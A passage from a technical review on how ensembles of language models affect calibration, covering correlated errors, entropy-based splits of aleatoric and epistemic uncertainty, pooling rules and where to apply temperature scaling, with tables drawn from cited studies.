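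The table applies both formulas to members that are each right 80% of the time. The correlations come from Turkmen and colleagues. On medical questions, they measured 0.4 to 0.5 between models from different developers and 0.7 to 0.8 between models from the same developer. On film reviews, the average was 0.90.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Lowest error of a very large ensemble | Chance that an answer with 90% of the votes is right |
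|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 10.5% | 97% |
| 0.75 | 16.6% | 81% |
| 0.90 | 18.7% | 68% |

At a correlation of 0.45, an answer with 90% of the votes is right 97% of the time, so the vote share is slightly underconfident. At a correlation of 0.90, the same vote share is overconfident by 22 points. Shared errors alone can therefore make vote shares overconfident. Models from different developers may differ enough to avoid this.

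Choosing members by accuracy ignores this. Turkmen and colleagues prove that the most accurate models form the best ensemble if their errors are independent. Correlated errors remove that guarantee, so for correlated models they add one member at a time, choosing the model $j$ with the largest

$$I(Y;X_j\mid X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label, $X_j$ is model $j$'s answer and $X_S$ are the answers of the members chosen so far. The score is the mutual information between $Y$ and $X_j$ given $X_S$. It equals the amount by which adding $X_j$ reduces the lowest log loss that any rule could achieve from the members' answers, so a model can score well by improving the ensemble's probabilities as well as by making more of its answers correct. A model that only repeats the answers of members already chosen scores zero, however accurate it is.

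On medical questions, choosing from 12 models by accuracy alone selected four OpenAI models in a row. The information rule began with two of them and then added models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Choosing only for difference performed poorly because it selected weak models early. With five members, the average error was 16.3% for the information rule and 17.0% for the most accurate models. The best single model had an error of 16.9% in one of the runs, so using the information rule's five models instead lowered the error by about half a point.

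The rule also needs labelled cases to estimate how often each pattern of true-or-false answers is right. Five members can produce 32 patterns, but 12 can produce 4,096. The researchers had about 6,700 labelled cases, and results got worse as they added more members. One could save labels by comparing a few carefully chosen candidates, starting with the strongest model and the best models from other developers.

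### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have independently tuned several copies of one base model on preferences, pooled their predictions and reported ECE. *Know When You're Wrong* compares tuning methods on identical data, but it uses one model per method and does not pool predictions. Its DPO pairs also differ from human preferences, because they contrast the correct label with a random wrong label or, for two of the tasks, an empty answer.

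The experiment could start from the SFT checkpoint of an openly documented model such as Tülu 3. Several groups of five members would then go through preference tuning, with the weights fully trainable because adapters limit how far members can move:

- **Seeds only:** all five learn from the same preference data and the same reward, with different seeds and data orders.
- **Separate rewards:** each learns from a reward model with its own pretraining, and from a different set of raters if the data allow.
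- **Separate base models:** each starts from a different developer's base model and receives the same tuning.

A fourth group would repeat SFT five times without preference tuning, because some of the benefit of pooling would appear there too.

The test questions should come from subjects outside the tuning data. For each member $m$ and question $j$, researchers would record the rise in confidence

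$$r_{mj}=c_{mj}-c_{0j}$$

where $c_{0j}$ is the confidence of the checkpoint from which the member started and $c_{mj}$ is its confidence after tuning. The correlation of $r_{mj}$ between members, taken over questions, measures whether tuning raises confidence on the same items. Counting how often members also choose the same wrong answer would show whether the pool could benefit from any differences. The study would then compare the members' average ECE with the pool's, before and after fitting one temperature on separate questions. Overconfidence that disappears with the temperature was a general habit, and what remains belongs to particular questions.

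The seeds-only group will probably keep most of its overconfidence after pooling, because its members share a reward and nearly all of their training, and models that branch late in training disagree little. Separate rewards should help somewhat, as they did for Eisenstein and colleagues. The seeds-only group is still worth running first, because if five seeds did remove most of the overconfidence, labs could improve calibration by repeating only the last and cheapest stage of training.

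## What disagreement between members says about the source of uncertainty

Pooling does not reveal errors that all members share. When members disagree, the way they differ may show why an answer is uncertain, and the remedy depends on the cause. A model that never learned the date of a treaty needs a reference work, but a model asked "Who is the president of this country?" needs to know which country is meant, and further training would not help.

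Uncertainty from missing knowledge is epistemic, and uncertainty in the question itself is aleatoric. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives a fair coin toss as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, because no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50%. Better training data or worked examples can reduce only the epistemic part.

### Splitting the entropy of the pool

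The entropy of the linear pool $\bar p$ measures the total uncertainty. Since $\bar p$ is the average of the members' distributions $p_m$,

$$H(\bar p)=-\sum_y \bar p(y)\log\bar p(y)=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_y p_m(y)\log\bar p(y)$$

For each member, $-\log\bar p(y)$ equals $-\log p_m(y)+\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}$. Substituting this gives

$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m D(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)$$

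The pool's entropy is therefore the members' average entropy plus their average divergence from the pool. This average divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the river example, and it is also the mutual information between the answer and the member. If someone picks a member at random and draws an answer from it, the mutual information is the average drop in the answer's entropy from learning which member produced it. Researchers usually interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty.

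Here are four pairs of members answering a two-option question, with logarithms to base 2, so that a 50/50 choice has an entropy of exactly 1 bit:

| Members' probabilities for A | Pool | Pool's entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.99, 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

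The top three pools are identical, so a user who sees only the pool cannot tell the three cases apart. If both members give A a probability of 0.50, all the uncertainty counts as aleatoric. If one gives 0.99 and the other 0.01, disagreement accounts for 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. In the bottom row, both members could be wrong even though the split shows almost no uncertainty from either source.

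Walha, Gruber and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models*, prove that the split works for any concave measure of uncertainty, not only entropy, because such a measure is never lower for the pool than for its members on average. With $p(1-p)$ as the measure, the 0.99 and 0.01 pair has a total uncertainty of 0.25, of which 0.24 is disagreement. The paper uses a measure that accounts for how similar answers are, so "somewhat high" and "extremely high" count as partly the same answer.

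### Disagreement between readings of a question

Treating disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge makes sense when the members are different models. Training pushes each model towards the true distribution of answers. If all of them reach it, they agree, and any remaining entropy comes from the question itself. If they fall short, their distributions should differ, unless the models fail in the same way.

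Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, keep the model fixed and vary how it should understand the question. A language model writes several clarifications, such as "'This country' refers to the US", and the answering model responds to the question with each one attached. For a question $X$ and a clarification $C$, the pool's entropy splits as

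$$H\bigl(q(Y\mid X)\bigr)=I(Y;C\mid X)+\mathbb{E}_{C}\,H\bigl(q(Y\mid X,C)\bigr)$$

The algebra is the same as before, but the aleatoric and epistemic labels are swapped. Disagreement $I(Y;C\mid X)$ now comes from different readings of the question, so it counts as aleatoric. Hou and colleagues treat the average entropy, which remains after the question is clarified, as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If the model gives answer A a probability of 0.99 under one reading and 0.01 under another, the user should say which reading they meant.

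They tested this with GPT-3.5, taking ten answers per prompt and grouping those with the same meaning. One test used 200 questions from AmbigQA, where annotators had marked which questions were ambiguous. The other used AmbigInst, a set of ambiguous and clear instructions that they generated with ChatGPT. AUROC in this table is the chance that an ambiguous input scores higher than a clear one.

| Score for ambiguity | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
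|---|---|---|
| Entropy of answers to the original input | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| Model's own rating of the ambiguity | 0.550 | 0.579 |
| Average entropy over five sets of worked examples | 0.536 | – |
| Disagreement, clarifications by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | – |
| Disagreement, clarifications by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement, clarifications supplied with the dataset | 0.898 | 0.967 |

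Disagreement across clarifications detected ambiguity far better than the alternatives. With 200 questions, an AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the gap on AmbigQA is too large to be chance. The bottom row shows how much the result depends on the clarifications, which matters because a deployed system would not have the dataset's own. Many AmbigQA ambiguities only become apparent after reading one or more Wikipedia pages, and a model that misses an ambiguity cannot write clarifications for it.

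Varying the worked examples did not separate ambiguous questions from clear ones. The average entropy over the five sets was 0.13 for both. Hou and colleagues explain that changing the examples does not train the model towards the true distribution, so the resulting predictions are a poor substitute for those of separately trained models.

The clarification method treats ambiguity as the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. A good model asked how a fair coin will land gives heads a 50% chance under every clarification, and the method would count that whole bit of entropy as missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their second term departs from the usual meaning of epistemic uncertainty, and they mainly evaluate the ambiguity term. To detect wrong answers, they use the total uncertainty instead. Its AUROC was 0.723 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.697 for varying the worked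 examples, a difference within the noise.

Cox and colleagues could interpret paraphrase variance as epistemic only to the extent that their paraphrases, unlike clarifications, did not favour one reading.

Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, leave the question unchanged and have a second model read the conflicting answers. When the first model was asked who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, some answers gave Robert Borden, who served until July, and others gave Arthur Meighen, who succeeded him. The answers differ because "in 1920" covers both men's terms. For a question about a torch, half the answers began with electrical energy and half with chemical energy, which shows that the first model was unsure what a battery stores.

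The second model labelled each uncertain question as ambiguous, as showing a knowledge gap, or as both. When Nan and colleagues clarified the questions and sampled again, uncertainty fell sharply for questions labelled ambiguous and barely changed for those labelled as knowledge gaps. This tests whether the labels identify the questions that clarification helps, which is more useful than checking the labels against annotators' opinions.

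### What an ensemble cannot show

Even when the members are different models, their disagreement captures only part of their epistemic uncertainty. For example, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that a language model that ignores the preceding text and always gives each token its overall frequency is perfectly calibrated. Five copies of this model would agree exactly, so the entropy split would count all their uncertainty as aleatoric, although using the preceding text would remove most of it.

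They therefore define epistemic uncertainty through log loss. Let $E$ be the loss that remains even for a perfect predictor, because text is partly unpredictable. If the members' average loss is $\bar L$ and the pool's loss is $L_{\text{pool}}$, then

$$\bar L-E=(\bar L-L_{\text{pool}})+(L_{\text{pool}}-E)$$

The left side is the members' epistemic uncertainty. Only the spread, $\bar L-L_{\text{pool}}$, is visible. The rest is what the pool still gets wrong, including errors that all members share. If the members average 2.0, the pool reaches 1.9 and a perfect predictor would reach 1.5, the spread is a fifth of the members' epistemic uncertainty.

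Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts on five series of public models and on small models they trained themselves. Each part shrank roughly as a power of the number of parameters $N$. The table gives the exponents and, calculated from them, the fraction of each part that remains when $N$ grows tenfold.

| Model family | Visible part shrinks as | Invisible part shrinks as | Visible part left | Invisible part left |
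|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | $N^{-0.200}$ | $N^{-0.285}$ | 63% | 52% |
| DataDecide, C4 data | $N^{-0.162}$ | $N^{-0.240}$ | 69% | 58% |
| DataDecide, Dolma data | $N^{-0.152}$ | $N^{-0.256}$ | 70% | 55% |
| Qwen | $N^{-0.118}$ | $N^{-0.276}$ | 76% | 53% |
| Delphi | $N^{-0.200}$ | $N^{-0.326}$ | 63% | 47% |
| Their own small models | $N^{-0.082}$ | $N^{-0.170}$ | 83% | 68% |

In every model family, the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble misses shrinks faster with model size than the part it reveals, so the revealed share grows, though slowly. If an ensemble revealed 20% of the epistemic uncertainty at one size, these exponents imply that it would reveal 23% to 26% in models ten times larger. The paper also gives a second spread exponent for Pythia, 0.138, which would make its share grow somewhat faster.

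These shares all depend on $E$, which nobody knows. For recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a central estimate of 0.317 per byte in natural-log units, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia model has a loss of about 0.49 per byte, so its reducible loss could be from 0.15 to 0.23. A spread of 0.02, which does not depend on the estimate of $E$, would then be between 9% and 13% of the reducible loss.

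The trend may not continue either. A power law for the members' total reducible loss fits the data about as well as separate laws for the two parts, but if the spread kept shrinking more slowly than the total, the visible share would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible. A second estimate of the visible share avoids relying on $E$ by using each model's divergence from a fixed reference model on the same passages. This estimate also rose overall with size in all five families, though its level depended on the choice of reference.

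The interpretation also requires calibrated models. For a calibrated model, the reducible loss is exactly the information in the preceding text that its predictions miss. For a miscalibrated one, it also includes calibration error. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked 45 public checkpoints by fitting corrections to their probabilities, and no correction lowered log loss by more than 0.34%. The models therefore had little calibration error that these corrections could remove, but a different correction might remove more.

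Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared preference-tuned models with base models and showed that the tuned models generally fail this condition. If pooling tuned models lowers log loss, part of the gain may come from softening exaggerated probabilities, so the spread between members no longer measures only missing knowledge.

### Why disagreement shrinks in larger models

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, offers an explanation for why disagreement declines as models grow. Suppose four models give A probabilities of 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01. Their disagreement is 0.92 bits. If we average each 0.99 model with a 0.01 model and treat each pair as a single member, both pairs give A 0.50, so disagreement is zero and the average entropy is 1 bit. All the uncertainty now counts as aleatoric, although the four models are the same.

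Kirsch proves the general case. As each group grows, its average prediction approaches the average over all models that training could have produced, so any two groups converge on the same prediction. He tested this by arranging 24 image classifiers as 24 single members, then 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. As the groups grew, disagreement between them on unfamiliar pictures shrank and became slightly less useful for telling unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones.

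He suspects that a large network does something similar internally, because each layer sums over many units. In ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits, wider members disagreed less, even on pictures of clothing, while their accuracy stayed about the same. He then took ten subsets of one wide network's weights, chosen to differ while still classifying the digits well. Together, these subsets recovered much of the disagreement among ten separately trained networks.

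Kirsch notes that other explanations could fit these results, and the experiments do not include language models. For image classifiers, extracting members from one network improved the ranking of errors but worsened calibration for the ResNet models.

In both Kirsch's result and the scaling laws, disagreement falls as models get larger. Kirsch did not measure the remaining error, but Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that it fell even faster than disagreement. Low disagreement between large models can therefore mean that they have learned more, that each has averaged out its internal uncertainty, or both. A disagreement threshold chosen on small models should not carry over to large ones. Comparing disagreement across questions within one ensemble is safer because the size of the members stays the same.

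### How preference tuning distorts the split

Low average entropy suggests a clear question only if members' probabilities reflect their uncertainty. In the tuning example from the discussion of paraphrases, a probability of 0.55 became 0.88. The table applies that example to pairs of models.

| Members | Probabilities for A | Pool's entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
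| Base, leaning opposite ways | 0.55, 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Tuned, leaning opposite ways | 0.88, 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Base, leaning the same way | 0.55, 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Tuned, leaning the same way | 0.88, 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

When the members favor opposite answers, tuning moves almost half a bit of uncertainty from aleatoric to epistemic, so a near toss-up looks like a question that only one model can answer reliably. When they favor the same answer, tuning removes half the uncertainty, and the question looks much clearer than it is. If tuning made the models nearly certain, their average entropy would approach zero on every question, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would count as epistemic.

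Results from GPT-3.5, a tuned model, fit this pattern. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the entropy of its answers averaged only 0.47, while its answers disagreed by 1.52 across the dataset's clarifications. The model could give several answers but mostly gave one when the question was not clarified. Hou and colleagues did not test its base model, so the experiment cannot show whether tuning caused this. They warn that their method relies on well-calibrated predictions.

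Disagreement between tuned models can still help find wrong answers, as it did for Hamidieh and colleagues. Inferring its cause is less reliable, because an ambiguous question and a missing fact can produce the same disagreement when each model is certain of its own answer.

### Objections to the split

Some researchers doubt that uncertainty has these two sources. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) gives the example of a die roll, which is predictable with enough detail about the throw and so is random only for a model that leaves that detail out. The paper makes an exception for fundamental physics, where some randomness is built into the theory. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) goes further and calls the distinction a modelling decision about where to stop refining. For example, "this country" is ambiguous to a model given only the question, but not to one also given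 the user's address.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. One equates it with the mutual information, and the other with whatever disappears as training data grow. Suppose the answer to a question is a hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the available data contain no information about it. The mutual information stays at 1 bit however much of those data a model sees, yet a single observation of another kind would settle the answer. Whether uncertainty is reducible thus depends on which data one can get.

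In July 2026, Alamri, Caprio and Brown, in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, argued that the same term changes its meaning with the system that someone deploys. They reverse the usual scoring: answers come from the models, and the true distribution $p^*$ is scored against them. The resulting loss is high if the models favour answers that are nearly impossible. With $I$ for the disagreement between members, it splits into

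$$-\sum_y\bar p(y)\log p^*(y)=D(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)+I+\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)$$

Suppose the two members give A probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If a developer will deploy one of them but has not decided which, the 0.92 bits of disagreement are uncertainty about that choice, so they count as epistemic. If the developer deploys the pool, no choice remains. The pool gives A a probability of 0.50, and the 0.92 bits become part of its entropy, which people conventionally call aleatoric. If the developer is designing the ensemble, the same quantity is diversity, and more of it can be an advantage. The left side of the equation has the same value whether the developer deploys one member at random or the pool.

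The remaining term, $D(\bar p\,\|\,p^*)$, measures how far the pool is from the truth, and nobody can compute it from the members' predictions. Two groups differ mainly over what to call it. Alamri and colleagues treat it as an external check, while Jimenez and colleagues, whom they discuss, count model bias as epistemic uncertainty that current estimates miss.

Whether disagreement matters also depends on the decision being made. Bickford-Smith and colleagues (2025), whose proposal Alamri and colleagues also discuss, define uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action, and its epistemic part as the amount by which further data should reduce that loss. Two models might disagree about which of two infections a patient has, but if the same drug treats both, their disagreement does not affect the choice of drug.

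Some researchers still defend the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Alamri and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Sale and colleagues that attributes the problems to current mathematical frameworks and keeps the distinction. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the distinction to track both kinds of uncertainty while a model writes out its reasoning. It approximates the epistemic part because exact calculation takes too much computation.

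The strongest practical case for the split is that it can suggest what to do next, provided that the ensemble varies the thing one wants to diagnose. Varying both the clarification $C$ and the model $M$ divides the pool's entropy into three parts:

$$H(Y)=I(Y;C)+I(Y;M\mid C)+H(Y\mid C,M)$$

Suppose a question has two equally likely readings, and two models answer with certainty under each. Under the first reading, both answer A. Under the second, one answers B and the other C. Averaged over readings and models, A has probability 0.50 and B and C have 0.25 each, so the entropy is 1.5 bits. Disagreement between readings accounts for 1 bit, and disagreement between models within a reading accounts for the other 0.5. The system should ask the user which reading they meant, and look up the answer only if they meant the second.

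## Combining predictions, and when to recalibrate

A user who has to act on an ensemble's answer needs one probability, whatever makes the members disagree. That probability depends on the rule that pools the members' predictions. It also depends on whether anyone recalibrates the predictions on labelled questions, and whether they do so before or after pooling.

### Pooling rules

Suppose one member gives option A a probability of 0.001 and another gives it 0.5. The linear pool, which is the arithmetic mean, gives 0.25. On a question with two options, the logarithmic pool averages the members' log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. These are −6.91 and 0, and their average of −3.45 corresponds to a probability of 0.03. The logarithmic pool therefore stays much closer to the more confident member's prediction than the linear pool does.

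The better choice depends on how often near-certain predictions are wrong. If A is right, the log loss is 1.38 for the linear pool and 3.48 for the logarithmic pool. If A is wrong, the losses are 0.29 and 0.03. The logarithmic pool therefore has the lower average loss only if A is right in fewer than about 11% of such cases. That condition is easily met if the member that gives A a probability of 0.001 is calibrated, but it may not be met if that member is preference-tuned. Huang and colleagues found that about 13% of the final Tülu 3 model's answers with a confidence of 0.95 or more were wrong, and questions on which another member is undecided are probably harder than average.

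Other rules give different results only when the ensemble has more members. This table shows the results of six of them for three invented ensembles of five members, again on a question with two options.

| Rule | 0.001, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.95 from all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
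| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| Share of votes for A | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Linear pool with half weight for the first member | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

In the first ensemble, one extreme member changes the logarithmic pool's answer from A to B, although the other four favour A. The median and the trimmed mean ignore that member, which helps if its output is broken. Ignoring members is harmful in the second ensemble, where the median gives A a probability of 0.99 whether the members split three to two or agree completely, and so discards the disagreement that should lower confidence. Rahaman and Thiery tried the median and the trimmed mean on ensembles of 30 image classifiers and found no consistent gain from either.

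The linear pool suits overconfident members that disagree. The vote share gives a similar result when members are nearly certain, but it assigns full confidence to an answer even if all five members chose it hesitantly. Unequal weights help when some members are known to be better. None of the rules lowers confidence in the third ensemble, where all five members agree at 0.95, so if that confidence is too high, only recalibration can correct it.

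The fixed rules perform similarly on real forecasts. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 1,121 pairs of language models that had given probabilities for future events. The linear pool's Brier score was at least as good as both members' for 66% of the pairs, compared with 61% for the logarithmic pool.

### Why a pool of calibrated members is too cautious

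In *Combining probability forecasts* (2010), Ranjan and Gneiting proved that a weighted average, or linear pool, of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and too cautious. For questions with two outcomes, the overconfidence score that Rahaman and Thiery use, described earlier, gives a short proof. A calibrated forecast scores zero, and a linear pool scores below the average of its members' scores by a weighted mean of the squared differences between their forecasts. If every member is calibrated and two of them ever differ, the pool's score is negative, so the pool is more accurate than its probabilities imply.

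The linear pool is too cautious because it doesn't account for how much the members' evidence adds up. Suppose two members each get an independent clue to a yes/no question, and each clue is right 80% of the time. A calibrated member then assigns a probability of 0.80 to the answer its clue suggests. The clues agree on 68% of questions, and when they do, the shared answer is right 94% of the time, but the linear pool still gives it a probability of 0.80.

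Now suppose that tuning has made both members overconfident, so that each gives 0.95 where 0.80 would be right.

| Members | Pool's confidence when they agree | Pool's confidence when they disagree | Pool's average confidence | Pool's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, 0.80 each | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Overconfident, 0.95 each | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Correct value | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

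The two overconfident members happen to produce an almost perfectly calibrated pool. Temperature scaling each member first, with a temperature of about 2.1, would lower their confidence from 0.95 to 0.80 and calibrate both, but the pool would then be underconfident by ten points.

The example depends on the members having independent clues. If both had the same clue, they would always agree, and their pooled confidence would be 0.95, but they would be right 80% of the time. Scaling the members would then be the right correction. The size of the correction depends on how much error the members share, which can be estimated from the pool's record on labelled questions but not from the members' individual calibration.

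### Four orders of pooling and scaling

Rahaman and Thiery compared four procedures for an ensemble that uses temperature scaling:

- *No calibration* averages the members' predictions and leaves the result alone.
- *Calibrate, then pool* fits a separate temperature for each member, to suit that member alone, and then averages.
- *Joint fitting* applies one shared temperature to every member before averaging, and chooses the temperature that gives the average the lowest log loss.
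- *Pool, then calibrate* averages first and then fits one temperature to the pool.

With $z_m$ for the logits of member $m$ and $T$ for the temperature, the last two procedures produce

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{z_m}{T}\Bigr)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{softmax}\Bigl(\frac{\log\bar p}{T}\Bigr)$$

where softmax is the function that turns logits into probabilities and $\bar p$ is the linear pool. With a logarithmic pool the two would be identical, because dividing each member's logits by $T$ and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first.

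With a linear pool, temperature scaling before pooling can change which answer has the highest probability, while scaling after pooling never does. At a temperature near zero, every member puts all its probability on its most probable answer, so the pool gives each answer its share of the members' votes. At a very high temperature, the pool ranks the answers by their average logits, as the logarithmic pool does. For the ensemble that gives one of two answers probabilities of 0.001, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, a temperature of 4 applied before averaging lowers the linear pool from 0.60 to 0.49, which changes the answer.

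Rahaman and Thiery's clearest results come from image classifiers trained on the full CIFAR-100 set:

| Predictions | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single models, unscaled | 70.8 | 0.098 | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Single models, each scaled | 70.8 | 0.021 | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| No calibration | 78.4 | 0.059 | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Calibrate, then pool | 78.4 | 0.132 | 0.859 | 0.331 |
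| Pool, then calibrate | 78.4 | 0.034 | 0.770 | 0.303 |

Calibrating the members before pooling more than doubled the pool's ECE compared with no calibration. The members were nearly calibrated, so their average confidence was close to their accuracy of 71%. Pooling raised accuracy by almost eight points. If all of the pool's calibration error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 65%, roughly six points below the members'.

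Joint fitting did about as well as scaling the pool in their other experiments, which used small training sets. The shared temperature left each member slightly overconfident, which offset the drop in confidence from averaging. In all their experiments the best temperature was below one, so scaling sharpened the predictions. Most of these classifiers were trained on blended images, which make a network less confident, so language models that are nearly certain of their answers may well need a temperature above one.

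Wu and Gales ran a similar test on CIFAR-100 with four types of network. They chose the temperatures to minimise ECE on 5,000 held-out images. For the last column, they used six temperatures, each for a different range of the pool's confidence.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | ECE, unscaled pool | ECE, scaled before pooling | ECE, scaled after pooling | ECE, six temperatures after pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
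| LeNet | 49.2 | 0.116 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.023 |
| DenseNet-100 | 81.3 | 0.025 | 0.021 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.7 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| Wide ResNet | 83.5 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

Scaling after pooling was at least as good as scaling before it for every network, but the gap was small. Wu and Gales probably chose the temperatures in the "before" column, one per member, to calibrate the pool. When they instead gave each member the temperature that best calibrated that member, the pool was underconfident for every network they plotted, as in Rahaman and Thiery's results. The six temperatures helped two networks and made no difference to the other two. Scaling to minimise ECE also raised DenseNet-100's log loss from 0.670 to 0.685. Fitting the temperature to log loss avoids that trade-off.

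Two further studies find that a single shared temperature works about equally well whether it is applied before or after averaging. Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025), in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, found this for classifiers of images, molecules, news articles and tabular data. Lobacheva, Chirkova and colleagues (2020), in *On Power Laws in Deep Ensembles*, found the same for image classifiers, though scaling before averaging was slightly better in most cases. They also found that even very large ensembles needed temperature scaling.

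Sharing one temperature across the members matters more than where it is applied, although the benefits of sharing are modest too. For Fredsgaard and Schmidt's image classifier, separate temperatures improved each member's ECE but worsened the pool's. A shared temperature improved the pool's ECE on three tasks but could worsen it on the fourth, the molecule task. Temperature scaling added no significant benefit when they had already used the ensemble's joint log loss to decide when to stop training. That stopping rule is available when training several adapters together, but not when combining finished models.

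### Overconfident pools of language models

The only text in these tests was news articles, classified by a small network trained from scratch. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) paired 14 open-weight, instruction-tuned language models in 30 ways and tested them on college exam questions, yes/no questions, hate speech and two sets of texts that take a position on an issue.

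Both models in a pair answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. A fitted curve first calibrates each model's confidence. A model then keeps its second answer only if its log-odds rose by more than a threshold, which the researchers also fitted. If the two remaining answers agree, with log-odds $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, the system's confidence is

$$\sigma\bigl(w(\ell_1+\ell_2)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

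If they disagree, it takes the more confident answer and uses $\sigma(w|\ell_1-\ell_2|)$.

With $w=1$, this formula treats the answers as independent evidence. Two models that each have a confidence of 0.80 get 0.94 together, which is correct in the example with two independent clues. With $w=0.5$ on a two-option question, the formula is the logarithmic pool and returns 0.80. Elahi and colleagues found that $w=1$ made the system overconfident, because the models partly repeat the same evidence, and do so more after reading each other's reasoning. Fitting $w$ on labelled questions improved ECE and the Brier score. Changing $w$ is the same as scaling the pooled log-odds with a temperature of $1/w$, so it doesn't change the ranking of answers.

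This combination was overconfident because it adds up its members' evidence, whereas a linear pool of calibrated models would have been underconfident. Both errors come from calibrating the members and then making an assumption about how they depend on one another. Recalibrating the combined output corrects either error.

### Against one model with a fitted temperature

Fitting a temperature takes little compute, so an ensemble should beat a temperature-scaled single model. Many comparisons do not test this fairly. Lobacheva and colleagues repeat an earlier warning that comparing log losses at unsuitable temperatures can rank models arbitrarily. Several studies described so far scaled only the single model, which then usually had the lower ECE, as when Dhar and colleagues compared a temperature fitted in the prompt with an average over five example orders.

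The fairest comparisons apply temperature scaling to both the single model and the ensemble, as one comparison of image classifiers on CIFAR-100 does. The scaled single model has the better ECE (0.021 against 0.034), but the scaled ensemble is 7.6 points more accurate and has a lower log loss (0.770 against 1.07), so a user who looked only at ECE would choose the worse predictor. Temperature scaling changes a classifier's confidence but cannot make its answers more accurate.

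For language models, Elahi and colleagues fitted a final temperature to every system, including the single model, which was the member of the pair that did better on validation questions. The Brier scores below compare confidence, taken from token probabilities, with whether the final answer is right. "Fused pair" is the method with the threshold and the discount $w$, and "weighted vote" gives fitted weights to all four answers from before and after the exchange.

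| Task | Best single model | Weighted vote | Fused pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.154 | 0.142 | 0.132 |
| VAST (positions on an issue) | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.203 |
| EZStance (positions on an issue) | 0.234 | 0.235 | 0.227 |

The fused pair improved the score by 14% on BoolQ, 6% on VAST and 3% on EZStance. Across all tasks and both ways of obtaining confidence, versions of this method had better scaled Brier scores than the baselines in 11 of 12 comparisons. The weighted vote clearly beat the single model on BoolQ and the exam questions, but was slightly worse on the other three tasks. Ensembles of language models can therefore beat a well-scaled single model, but the gains are smaller than for image classifiers and depend on the combination rule. The pair also had more fitted parameters than the single model, and its models exchanged reasoning as well as pooling their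 predictions, so the table does not show how much pooling alone contributes.

### Learning the weights

The members' weights can also be fitted on labelled questions, as with the learned prompt weights discussed earlier. Wu and Gales fitted weights for an ensemble of all four of their network types. LeNet, which is far less accurate than the others, got a weight of 0.02, while Wide ResNet got 0.49. Accuracy was 83.8%, barely above Wide ResNet's own, but log loss fell from 0.612 to 0.570 after scaling. The weighted pool still needed that scaling, which lowered its ECE from 0.022 to 0.012, even though each type of network was already calibrated.

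Peng and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether two weaker forecasters can replace a stronger one. Their data come from ForecastBench, which collects questions about future events and scores the forecasts once the events are settled. They formed 16 groups of 7 to 18 language models that had answered the same questions, found the model with the best Brier score in each group, and paired up only the others. The learned linear rule is

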